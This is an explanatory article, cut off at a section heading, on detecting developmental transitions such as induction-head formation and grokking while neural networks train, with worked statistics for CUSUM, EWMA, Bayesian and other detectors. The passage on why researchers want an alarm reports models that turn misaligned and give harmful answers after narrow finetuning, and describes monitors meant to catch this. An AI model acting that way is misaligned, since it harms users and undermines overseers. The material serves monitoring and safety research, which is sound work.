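# Online change-point detection of developmental transitions during neural network training

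## Developmental transitions and what it means to detect one during training

Online change-point detection is a branch of statistics concerned with noticing, as measurements arrive one after another, that the process behind them has changed. It is useful to neural network researchers because a network in training does not always improve evenly. It sometimes passes through a developmental transition, a period in which its internal structure or behaviour changes in kind (also called a "phase transition", "phase change" or "breakthrough"). Most studies locate these periods after training has ended. Newer questions are whether anyone can recognise a transition during training, how early or late they would recognise it, and how often they would be mistaken. The evidence on these questions comes mostly from small networks.

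### Training runs, steps, the loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run starts with random parameter values and adjusts them over thousands or millions of training steps. In each step, a program measures the network's errors on a small batch of examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces those errors.

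The loss measures the model's errors. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss at one position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this over positions and texts. The loss at a position is about 0.69 nats if the model assigned the correct token a probability of one half, and zero if it assigned a probability of one.

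The program also periodically saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. Researchers can load it later and run any test on the network as it was at that step.

The loss usually falls smoothly during training, which makes progress look uniform. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that much of this smoothness comes from averaging. If a network improves abruptly on many different groups of examples, each at a different time, the average loss still falls smoothly.

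### Induction heads and grokking

The best-known transition in language models is the formation of induction heads. Current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head brings in information from earlier positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by a copying rule: if token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of B the next time A appears. For example, if a story has mentioned "Mrs Kowalski" once, the head makes "Kowalski" more likely when "Mrs" comes up again.

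The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before. The induction head then uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier A and copies it into the prediction. Because the rule works for any A and B, researchers can test for it by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice and measuring whether the head attends to the right positions in the first copy.

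Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text. They measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference rose from below 0.15 nats before the window to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. The ordinary loss curve shows only a small bump at this point.

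Single-layer models cannot combine two heads in this way, and they showed no such change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models acquired the ability too, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that the heads cause the improvement in small models. For large models the evidence is correlational and comes from only 15 points in time.

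Grokking is a different kind of transition, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer of about 400,000 parameters on tables of mathematical operations. In their best-known example, the network saw half of the table for division modulo 97 (division in a number system that wraps around at 97) and had to fill in the rest. It reached near-perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps, but on the other half only near step 1,000,000, with very little sign of progress before step 100,000. The researchers chose settings to show how late generalisation can begin, so a million steps is an extreme case. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For one operation, when the network saw 25–30% of the table, removing a further 1% increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%.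 Some operations never generalised within the allotted training steps.

Researchers are still studying why the delay occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one possibility, that the network first fits the examples with internal features that barely move from their starting values, and only later develops features that match the structure of the problem. Studies of the internals of grokked networks suggest something similar. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the circuit that generalises grows gradually during the long plateau, and accuracy jumps once that circuit is complete and the network sheds its memorised answers. They also warn that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to the training of large language models. Grokking is useful for research on detection because the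 runs take little compute, so researchers can repeat them many times, and because the moment of generalisation is easy to see.

### Segmenting, detecting and forecasting

Researchers do three different things with transitions, and the published results are easy to misread if one confuses them.

Retrospective segmentation divides a finished run into stages using the whole series of measurements. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this for a two-layer language model of about 3 million parameters. At each checkpoint they estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current parameters, or roughly how many ways the parameters can change slightly without changing the loss. They smoothed the resulting curve and took the points where it was briefly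 flat as stage boundaries. This gave five stages, in which the model learned two-token statistics, learned longer common phrases, formed previous-token heads, formed induction heads, and finally converged. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanies the research, points out that many of these stages are invisible in the loss.

Another example shows why such methods do not work during training. Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and dated each sudden change in a measurement f with the formula

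break(f, Δ) = argmaxₜ { [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)] }

The first bracket is the change over the next Δ steps, and the second is the change over the previous Δ steps. The formula picks the step t where the difference is greatest, which is where the curve bends most sharply upward. If Δ is 5,000, deciding whether step 50,000 is the transition requires a reading from step 55,000 and a comparison with every other step in the run, including those that have not happened yet.

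Online detection has neither of these advantages. At each step, the detector has only past data and must decide whether a change has already begun. With less data, it will sometimes be late and sometimes wrong, and the statistical theory is largely about the tradeoff between delay and error.

A forecast predicts when a transition will occur, and it can be made without observing the run. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation in the batch size and the context size (the length of text the model processes at once) predicts when induction heads will form, regardless of model size. The equation can be evaluated before training starts. However, as Howe (2026) observes in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, it predicts the same timing for every run with the same settings, although runs that differ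 only in their random starting point form induction heads at different times.

### Precursor, onset, alarm and event

Four points on a timeline are enough to describe how well a detector performs. In the following hypothetical training run, a monitor reads the loss every 100 steps.

| Mark | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | 4,000 | Previous-token heads begin to form, a measurable change that reliably comes before the event |
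| Onset | 5,000 | The monitored signal, here the loss, truly begins to behave differently |
| Alarm | 5,300 | The detector reports a change |
| Event | 6,200 | The model first passes a fixed test of copying repeated text |

Detection delay is the time from onset to alarm, here 300 steps, or three readings. Lead time is the time from alarm to event, here 900 steps. The alarm therefore came late relative to the onset but still before the event. If the ability had developed faster and the event had fallen at step 5,200, the same detector with the same delay would have had a lead time of minus 100 steps.

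A quick detector therefore does not guarantee a useful warning, because much depends on how long before the event the chosen signal has its onset. A second monitor that tracked the precursor itself, with its onset at step 4,000, would give 1,900 steps of warning with the same 300-step delay.

Howe found the same effect in real training runs. Across 30 small transformers, an alarm on the previous-token head came a median of 975 steps before induction emerged. An alarm on the training loss, even with the best possible threshold, came a median of 50 steps before. Howe calls the loss alarm a nowcast because it in effect detects the change as it happens.

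BERT's grammatical ability also has a precursor. Chen and colleagues found that the model begins to judge difficult grammatical sentences correctly only after attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations suddenly appear. Both changes occur during a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Chen and colleagues also suppressed the specialised heads in further runs and found that the grammatical ability depends on them. This matters for monitoring because a precursor that the later ability needs is more likely to keep appearing first than one that came first by chance.

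Lead time is the easier of the two quantities to measure because a test determines when the event occurs, whereas the onset usually has to be estimated by segmenting the run afterwards or built into simulated data. Neither quantity covers false alarms, where the detector raises an alarm but the event never occurs. To measure those, researchers need control runs in which the transition does not or cannot occur.

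### Why researchers want an alarm

Much of the interest in detecting transitions comes from developmental interpretability, a research programme that tries to understand a network's structure by studying how it forms. Its proponents expect most of the danger in training to lie in sudden, undesired changes to a model's capabilities or values. People can see where a slowly changing model is heading, but that kind of extrapolation fails at a transition. Proponents hope an alarm would show researchers when and where to look, so that they could examine the model closely, prevent an unwanted trait from forming, or stop the run.

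Barez and colleagues argue that if a capability can appear after a small amount of further training, a clean test result on an intermediate checkpoint gives only limited assurance about the finished model. They add that nearly all the evidence for early warning so far is retrospective.

A less ambitious use is to decide when to run tests that require a lot of computation. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies models that begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after extra training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad financial advice. Checking for this at every checkpoint means generating and grading many answers. The paper's monitor instead measures the model's internal activity every 10 steps, and a high reading is the cue to run the full test. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous,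 the alarm came at or before that change, and in the other four it came late or not at all.

A reader on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, questioned whether dangerous capabilities arrive at a distinct point in training. The reader wrote that grokking seems to show that the part of a network that generalises can strengthen continuously, in which case a dangerous capability may also develop gradually. The proponents replied that they do not expect every dangerous capability to appear suddenly, but they start with the ones that do because those are the hardest to anticipate. They also argued that a part can strengthen steadily without its effect on what the whole network computes growing steadily, and that induction heads are a more typical case than grokking.

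The evidence since then supports some of each position. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, while the sharp transition appeared only in their combined effect. This is encouraging for early warning, because slow internal growth before a sudden change in behaviour gives a monitor time to act. But it complicates the statistics, because classical change-point methods assume that the signal changes at a definite step. If the signal changes gradually, no single step is the correct onset, and the detection delay depends partly on how the onset is defined.

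### How the choice of measure dates the event

The apparent date of a transition can also depend on how it is measured. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is about p to the power L. With five tokens, a steady rise in p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 produces accuracies of about 3%, 17% and 59%. A plot of accuracy alone shows almost nothing and then a steep climb. A small test exaggerates this because a model whose true accuracy is 3% will score zero on 20 questions more often than not.

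The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), instead falls linearly as p increases. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers in a comparable way, and the jumps disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appear under two all-or-nothing measures.

Their data compare models of different sizes, whereas a training run compares one model with itself at different times. The arithmetic is the same, so the warning applies to training runs too. However, when Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis of BERT with continuous measures, the transitions remained. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric accounts for some reported jumps, but that others also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in the network's internal representations.

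Even with a good metric, someone has to choose the threshold that marks a transition. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) dates grokking to the first step where test accuracy crosses 99%. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires accuracy to reach 98% and stay there for three consecutive evaluations, because at high learning rates (large parameter changes per step) it can swing above and below the threshold. Someone monitoring a live run therefore can't confirm grokking until the third of these evaluations. Nghiem and colleagues count a model as dangerous once more than 6% of its gradable answers are misaligned, a threshold they chose with the help of their calibration data.

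Howe at first dated the transition to the step where a run reached half of its own maximum score. In one set of public models, a single outlier late in training distorted the maximum and therefore the date. The rule also cannot be applied during training, because the maximum is not yet known. Howe replaced it with a fixed threshold, which requires the model to predict repeated random text better by at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations.

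These choices affect the lead time. If accuracy passes 50% at step 5,200 and 99% at step 7,000, an alarm at step 5,300 is 100 steps late by the 50% criterion and 1,700 steps early by the 99% criterion. Lead times from studies that use different criteria are therefore not directly comparable.

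## Sequential detectors, their thresholds and their delay

The warning an alarm gives depends on the detector as well as on the signal and the event criterion. Statisticians have studied detectors since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart devised charts for spotting faults in factory production. Their theory can be used to estimate the shortest possible delay for a given frequency of false alarms, but it assumes much tidier data than a training run produces, so the estimates tend to be too short.

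### Stopping rules and average run length

Suppose that readings arrive one at a time, each drawn independently. They come from a probability distribution f₀ until some unknown moment, the onset, and from a different distribution f₁ from then on. An online detector raises an alarm when its stopping rule is met. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal as detecting the change as quickly as possible subject to a limit on false alarms.

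False alarms are usually limited by setting a minimum average run length, the expected number of readings before a false alarm when nothing changes. Statisticians often call its reciprocal the false-alarm rate, which is per reading and differs from the share of control runs in which a detector alarms.

The simplest stopping rule, a version of Shewhart's chart, raises an alarm when a single reading exceeds a limit. If the readings follow a bell curve, a limit 2.75 standard deviations above their normal average gives a false alarm about once in 336 readings. But if the average then rises by one standard deviation, only 4% of the new readings exceed the limit, and the rule takes 25 readings on average to raise an alarm. It is slow because it uses only the latest reading.

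### CUSUM

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive readings. The evidence in a reading x is its log-likelihood ratio,

ℓ(x) = ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ]

This is positive if x is more probable after the change than before, and negative if it is less probable. On average it is below zero before the onset and above zero afterwards. CUSUM keeps a running total W that cannot fall below zero,

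Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Resetting at zero matters because a plain sum would sink further and further during a long uneventful period, and the evidence after a change would first have to make up that deficit.

For a bell curve whose average rises by δ standard deviations, ℓ(x) works out as δ(x − δ/2). Dividing by δ gives the form that most practitioners use:

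Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

The constant k is called the allowance, and a reading adds to the sum only if it exceeds k. The best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*, university lecture slides), so the common default of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

Here is a CUSUM with allowance 0.5 and threshold 4 on eleven readings, where the change comes after the fifth.

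| Reading | Value | Value minus 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 6 (first after the change) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.6 |

The sum passes 4 on the sixth reading after the change. No reading comes near the limit of 2.75, so the simpler rule would not yet have raised an alarm. The CUSUM also estimates the onset as the last time the sum was zero. Here that is after reading 5, which is correct.

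This CUSUM detects only increases. To detect a decrease, such as a drop in the loss, one can reverse the sign of the readings or run a second CUSUM for decreases alongside the first.

### Average run length and delay in a published table

SAS, a statistical software company, publishes a table of average run lengths for CUSUMs on independent, normally distributed readings. With allowance 0.5 and threshold 4, a one-sided CUSUM gives a false alarm every 335 readings on average. After a shift of one standard deviation, it takes 8.38 readings on average to raise the alarm, so the example above was slightly faster than average. Adding a second CUSUM to detect falls halves the average time between false alarms to 168 readings and leaves the delay at 8.38.

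The next table gives the average number of readings until an alarm for this setting, for the single-reading limit of 2.75, and for a CUSUM tuned to a shift of three standard deviations (allowance 1.5, threshold 1.5). The CUSUM figures come from SAS, and the others are calculated from the normal distribution.

| Shift in standard deviations | Single-reading limit | CUSUM, allowance 0.5 | CUSUM, allowance 1.5 |
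|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 336 | 335 | 550 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 27 | 94 |
| 1 | 25 | 8.4 | 21 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

CUSUM is most useful for small, lasting shifts. Checking single readings detects a shift of three standard deviations just as quickly. The last column shows the effect of guessing the size of the change wrongly. The CUSUM tuned to a large shift takes 21 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, although it also gives fewer false alarms.

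An average run length of 335 is short compared with many training runs. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of at least one false alarm in N readings is about 1 − e^(−N/γ), where γ is the average run length. With an average run length of 335, a control run of 1,000 readings has about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance at 5% requires an average run length of about 19,500.

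Raising the threshold makes false alarms less likely but lengthens the delay. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at reading 500, too small to see on a plot of the data. A CUSUM with threshold 2 detected it 60 readings later. With threshold 1 it would have reacted sooner, but it would also have given a false alarm at reading 112.

### Page–Hinkley and EWMA

The Page–Hinkley test, which programmers often use on data streams, is closely related to CUSUM. It keeps a plain cumulative sum with no reset and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest value so far. Xie and colleagues show that a CUSUM can also be written this way. In the example, the plain sum falls to −2.7 at reading 5 and climbs to 1.9 at reading 11, a rise of 4.6, which equals the CUSUM value.

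In practice, Page–Hinkley differs by usually subtracting the average of all the readings so far, because the user doesn't know the normal level in advance. Readings from after the change therefore soon enter the average. In the example, the running average climbs from −0.04 at reading 5 to 0.67 at reading 11, and the Page–Hinkley statistic with the same allowance reaches only 1.9 instead of 4.6, so it would not raise an alarm at threshold 4. The effect is large here because only five readings precede the change, and it shrinks as that period gets longer.

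An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) smooths the readings with

Zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)Zₙ₋₁

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm when Z leaves a set range. The weight of each old reading shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ at every step. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of Z settles at one third of that of the readings, so a limit of three standard deviations is 1.0. In the example, Z is 0.96 at reading 11, just short of an alarm. The method is easy to program and does not require a model of what the readings look like after a change.

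EWMA also works on several signals at once and on quantities other than averages. Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CHASM* that the dependence between readings can change while each signal's average and spread stay the same. Their method estimates a matrix that predicts each set of readings from the previous set, then applies a multivariate EWMA to changes in the matrix's main eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how the system grows, decays and oscillates).

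### When the size of the change is unknown

The CUSUM formula needs f₁, but someone watching for a transition rarely knows how large the change will be. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) tries every possible size as well as every possible onset and keeps the combination that fits best. For a bell curve with a known baseline, the best-fitting shift over the last m readings is their average, and the evidence for it is

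(sum of the last m readings)² / 2m

The detector calculates this for every m and takes the largest value. In the example, the last six readings add up to 7.6, which gives 7.6² / 12 = 4.8, with an estimated shift of 1.27 standard deviations. This is slightly above the 4.6 from the CUSUM, which assumed a shift of exactly 1. But estimating the shift also raises the statistic when the readings are only noise, so the GLR needs a higher threshold for the same average run length.

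The GLR is also slower to compute, because in general it has no simple recursion and the number of possible onsets grows with every reading. Xie and colleagues describe versions that look back over only a limited window, and a mixture method that averages over possible change sizes instead of using the best-fitting one.

*Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) uses a windowed GLR to detect when a network's training data switch to a new task. It treats the mean and variance of the network's prediction scores as unknown both before and after the change. Each test splits a window of scores at every allowed position and checks whether a separate mean and variance for each part fit much better than one mean and variance for the whole window.

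Testing many windows in succession would normally produce more false alarms, so Titsias and colleagues fix a total error budget δ and give window i (counting from zero) the share (1 − η)ηⁱδ, where η is slightly below 1. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many windows there are. With their setting of η = 0.99, the first window gets 1% of the budget.

The scores come from running a saved checkpoint on data it was not trained on, which keeps them independent as long as the data distribution stays the same. Researchers can't use this method directly to detect developmental transitions, because the checkpoint is frozen and its scores can reveal changes in the data but not in the network.

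### Bayesian online change-point detection

The detectors described so far each compare one number with a threshold. The method in Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) instead keeps a probability for each possible run length, the number of readings since the last change. It also needs a hazard rate, the assumed probability that a change comes at any given reading. In the simplest case this is a constant 1/λ, where λ is the expected number of readings between changes. Adams and MacKay set λ to 250 in their tests on measurements from a drilled well and on daily stock returns.

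After each new reading, the algorithm does the following:

1. For every possible run length, it calculates how probable the new reading is, based only on the readings in that run.
2. It multiplies this by the old probability of the run length and by 1 − 1/λ. This is the case in which the run continues.
3. It multiplies the same two numbers by 1/λ and adds up the results over all run lengths. This is the case in which a new run begins.
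4. It divides everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

After a jump in the signal, the long run lengths still predict readings near the old level, so their probabilities shrink with each new reading. The predictions from short run lengths quickly adjust to the new level, so these run lengths gain most of the probability.

With a constant hazard rate, the algorithm always gives a run length of exactly zero a probability of 1/λ, whatever the data, because steps 2 and 3 use the same numbers apart from the hazard. Evidence for a change appears only over the next few readings, so an alarm rule has to use something else, such as the probability that a change has occurred within the last 20 readings.

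The exact calculation gets slower as readings accumulate, because each one adds another possible run length. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths with negligible probability. *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) instead merges neighbouring change times whose estimates of the new level are similar. This keeps some probability on every possible time and estimates more accurately when the change occurred. The method allows for at most one change, which can be in the slope, or in the average of a signal with a seasonal pattern.

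A 95% probability that something has changed is only as reliable as the assumed hazard rate and model. To control false alarms in their simulations, Yang and colleagues choose the threshold by running the detector on data without a change, as one would for CUSUM, rather than relying on this probability.

### PELT needs the whole series

Studies that divide a finished run into stages can use offline methods such as PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). According to *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018), PELT aims to minimise a penalised sum of costs. The cost of a segment measures how badly a single model fits it, for instance the sum of squared distances from the segment's average, and each extra boundary adds a fixed penalty β.

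PELT works through the series from left to right. For each point t, it finds the cheapest way to divide everything up to t:

F(t) = min over s < t of { F(s) + cost of the segment from s + 1 to t + β }

Trying every s at every t takes time proportional to the square of the series length. PELT saves time by permanently discarding any s that can never again be the best place for the last boundary. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) explains that this is possible when splitting a segment always lowers its cost by at least a known amount. If an early s is already so much worse than the best choice at t that this amount can't make up the difference, no later data can make that s the best choice. According to *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), which presents the method, the running time then grows in proportion to the series length, provided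 that the number of changes does too.

For all eleven readings of the CUSUM example, one boundary after reading 5 lowers the cost from 6.8 to 2.1, so PELT finds the correct boundary if the penalty is below about 4.7. It uses the six readings after the boundary to do this. Someone could rerun PELT after every new reading, but an extra reading can move or remove boundaries that PELT reported earlier, and the penalty does not measure how often the repeated runs would give a false alarm.

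### The limit on delay

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how quickly any detector can react. Nobody can build a detector that has the shortest delay for every possible onset, so he considered the worst case, taking the least favourable onset and the least favourable readings before it. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, summarise his result. For a long average run length γ, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is about

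delay ≈ ln γ / D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀, which is the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading taken after the change. A detector needs about ln γ of evidence to raise an alarm without exceeding the allowed false-alarm rate. Each reading after the change supplies D on average, so the delay is about ln γ / D readings.

Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this limit as γ grows, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ. The proofs require f₀ and f₁ to be known and the readings to be independent.

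When the mean of a normal distribution shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. With an average run length of 10,000, whose natural logarithm is 9.2, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 9.2 / 0.5 ≈ 18 readings to detect, and a shift of three standard deviations takes about 9.2 / 4.5 ≈ 2. Tripling the shift relative to the noise therefore cuts the delay by a factor of nine. For a monitor that reads its signal every 100 steps, 18 readings take 1,800 steps.

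The formula is only a first-order approximation, and the SAS table shows how far off it is for a shift of one standard deviation and an allowance of 0.5.

| Threshold | Average run length | Delay in the table | ln γ / D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 15.7 |

The formula gives about 3.3 readings too many each time because it leaves out a constant, which matters less as the delay grows. At an average run length of 10,000, the real delay is probably closer to 15 readings than to 18. A longer average run length adds fairly little delay. In the table, every two extra readings of delay make false alarms nearly three times rarer.

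Lorden also proved that a threshold of ln γ on the log-likelihood sum guarantees an average run length of at least γ. This bound is conservative. In the worked example, a threshold of 4 guarantees an average run length of at least e⁴ ≈ 55, but the actual average is 335.

### The cost of monitoring many series

Monitoring many signals at once, such as a score for each attention head, produces more false alarms. If each signal has a false alarm about every 10,000 readings, then 1,000 signals read together have one about every 10 readings.

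To bring the overall frequency back to one in 10,000 readings, each series needs an average run length of 10 million. The bound is proportional to the logarithm of the run length, which rises from 9.2 to 16.1, so the bound rises by 75% for any size of shift. For a shift of one standard deviation, it goes from about 18 readings to 32.

This is a small added delay for monitoring a thousand times as many series, and the true increase is smaller if the series tend to move together. The calculation also assumes that only one series changes. If a transition shifts many independent series at once, a detector that sums their evidence can be faster than a detector on a single series.

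The same arithmetic applies to many readings in one series. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies detectors for the point in an answer where a language model starts to make things up. A typical answer has about 120 tokens. To keep false alarms to 1% of accurate answers, the false-alarm rate per token must be about 0.01%, roughly 120 times lower.

### Autocorrelation, drift and an estimated baseline

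The guarantees so far assume independent readings from a fixed and known baseline. A training run usually violates all of these conditions.

Autocorrelation means that successive readings resemble each other, and smoothing creates it. If each reading is the average of the last ten loss values, two consecutive readings share nine of those values. A few high readings in a row are then much weaker evidence of a change than independent readings would be, but an ordinary CUSUM adds them up as if they were independent.

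Suppose the correlation between consecutive readings is 0.5 and fades geometrically at longer lags. The variance of a long sum of readings is then three times what it would be if the readings were independent, so the CUSUM threshold has to be roughly three times as high to keep the same average run length. Each reading also gives even the best possible detector only a third as much evidence, so the bound on delay for a shift of one standard deviation at an average run length of 10,000 rises from 18 readings to about 55.

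Itkin measured a much stronger correlation of 0.94 between successive scores of a neural network detector. By the standard theory for correlated data, this should have lengthened the delay from about 6 tokens to about 126, but the actual delay was 11.5 tokens. The theory describes long-run behavior, and this detector reacted before its scores lost their correlation, which took about 22 tokens. Neither formula is therefore accurate for a fast detector on strongly correlated readings, and measuring the delay directly is safer.

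Drift is a gradual change in the baseline. The loss drifts throughout training because the network keeps improving. Suppose a signal falls steadily by 0.01 standard deviations per reading, with no other change. After 50 readings, it is half a standard deviation below its starting level, and a CUSUM that detects falls with an allowance of 0.5 begins to climb. Ignoring noise, it passes a threshold of 4 at about reading 78. The same drift keeps pushing a CUSUM that detects rises back to zero, which can hide a real increase.

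A slow developmental transition also looks like drift. If the signal moves by 0.1 standard deviations per reading, the same CUSUM raises an alarm after about 14 readings. The detector can distinguish a transition from ordinary progress only if the transition is faster or takes a different form, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as normal progress.

Researchers must also estimate the baseline, usually from early readings. The average of 16 independent readings typically differs from the true average by about 0.25 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, normal readings seem slightly high, which cuts the average run length before a false alarm at threshold 4 from 335 to 77, according to the SAS table. If the estimate is equally too high, a real shift of one standard deviation looks like 0.75, and the delay rises from 8.4 to 13.3 readings.

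More early readings make the estimate more accurate, but the detector can't do anything useful until it has collected them. If the signal drifts, the early readings also become out of date.

### Remedies for these problems

The most direct way to deal with autocorrelation is to model it. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's theory to dependent readings. His version of CUSUM uses the probability of each reading given all the earlier ones. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that the delay is still about ln γ divided by the evidence per reading, as long as that evidence settles to a steady average. The simple CUSUM recursion generally no longer works, so Lai proposed checking only the onsets within a recent window.

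A common way to handle drift is to subtract a fitted trend and monitor the residuals. The methods of Yang and colleagues can also detect a change in slope directly, which suits a signal that always falls but sometimes falls faster. Monitoring the difference between consecutive readings instead removes a steady trend, but it also turns a lasting jump into a single unusual reading, which CUSUM detects poorly.

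Researchers can use block resampling to choose a threshold without a formula for the autocorrelation. They take the residuals from a period or control run with no transition, cut them into blocks longer than the correlation lasts, and join randomly chosen blocks into many artificial series with no change. They then run the detector on these series and raise the threshold until false alarms are as rare as required.

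The control data then limit how accurate the threshold can be. Reusing the same few blocks can't show how a signal behaves in rare conditions absent from those blocks, which matters most for long average run lengths. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, likewise proposes setting the threshold from a reference period of normal behaviour, but for language models already in use. She warns that readings from such models depend on each other and may continue to change after an alarm.

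CUSUM requires the distributions of readings before and after a change, but nobody knows them, so learned versions estimate the statistic from data. *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection* (2022) trains a small neural network to tell recent readings from a stock of normal ones. In theory, the best possible network of this kind outputs the log-likelihood ratio that CUSUM needs. At each step, the method takes the network's average output on recent readings, subtracts its average output on normal readings and a small constant, and adds the result to a running total. The constant keeps the total near zero when nothing has changed. The method needs no examples of the change, but its theoretical guarantee on delay is weaker than that of a CUSUM with the true distributions.

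Itkin compared detectors that each gave a false alarm about every 100 tokens. A CUSUM that wrongly assumed 33 features were normally distributed took about 41 tokens to detect a change. Detectors that checked one token at a time took 31 tokens with a linear score and 18 with a more flexible one. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, took 11.5 with a CUSUM applied to its output. About two thirds of the improvement from 31 to 11.5 tokens came from a better score for each token, and accumulating the scores accounted for about 4.5 tokens of it.

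Itkin also extends the delay formula to any score by replacing D with the evidence that the score extracts. His network extracted 0.78 units of evidence per token out of an estimated 3.5, so its delay was far longer than the theoretical limit of 1.3 tokens. Neither rescaling the scores nor adding features helped. The delays also hide many misses, because they count only the cases that the detectors caught, and the best detector caught just 24%. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average was 56 to 66 tokens.

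E-detectors control false alarms under much weaker assumptions. They build on the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a relative of CUSUM that keeps the quantity

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ), with R₀ = 0

As long as nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio averages 1, so R grows by 1 per reading on average. If the detector raises an alarm when R reaches 335, a false alarm takes at least 335 readings on average, so the threshold is a guaranteed minimum for the average run length. In the worked example, R rises from 101 at reading 10 to 338 at reading 11, so this detector would raise an alarm at the same reading as the CUSUM.

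The argument works for any nonnegative factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 before the change, even if the factor is not a likelihood ratio. For example, if a reading x lies between 0 and 1 and its expected value given the past is at most 0.3 before the change, the factor 1 + 2(x − 0.3) qualifies, whatever the shape of the distribution. An e-detector uses factors of this kind, so its guarantee does not require the readings to be normally distributed or independent.

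The condition "given the past" is hard to meet, though, when readings are autocorrelated, because a high reading raises the expected value of the next one and the limit of 0.3 has to hold even then. The user needs a limit high enough to cover these normal swings, but a higher limit delays detection. A baseline that drifts toward the limit causes the same problem. E-detectors remove the need to know the distributions, but the user still has to know how high the expected reading can go before a change.

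## Monitoring the loss and other inexpensive measures

The training loss is the obvious series to feed to a detector because the training program already computes it at every step, for any network and any task. However, the raw loss violates almost every assumption behind the detectors described so far. Researchers can correct much of this, but many transitions do not show up even in a clean loss series, so they have also tried other measures that take little compute.

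### How the loss breaks a detector's assumptions

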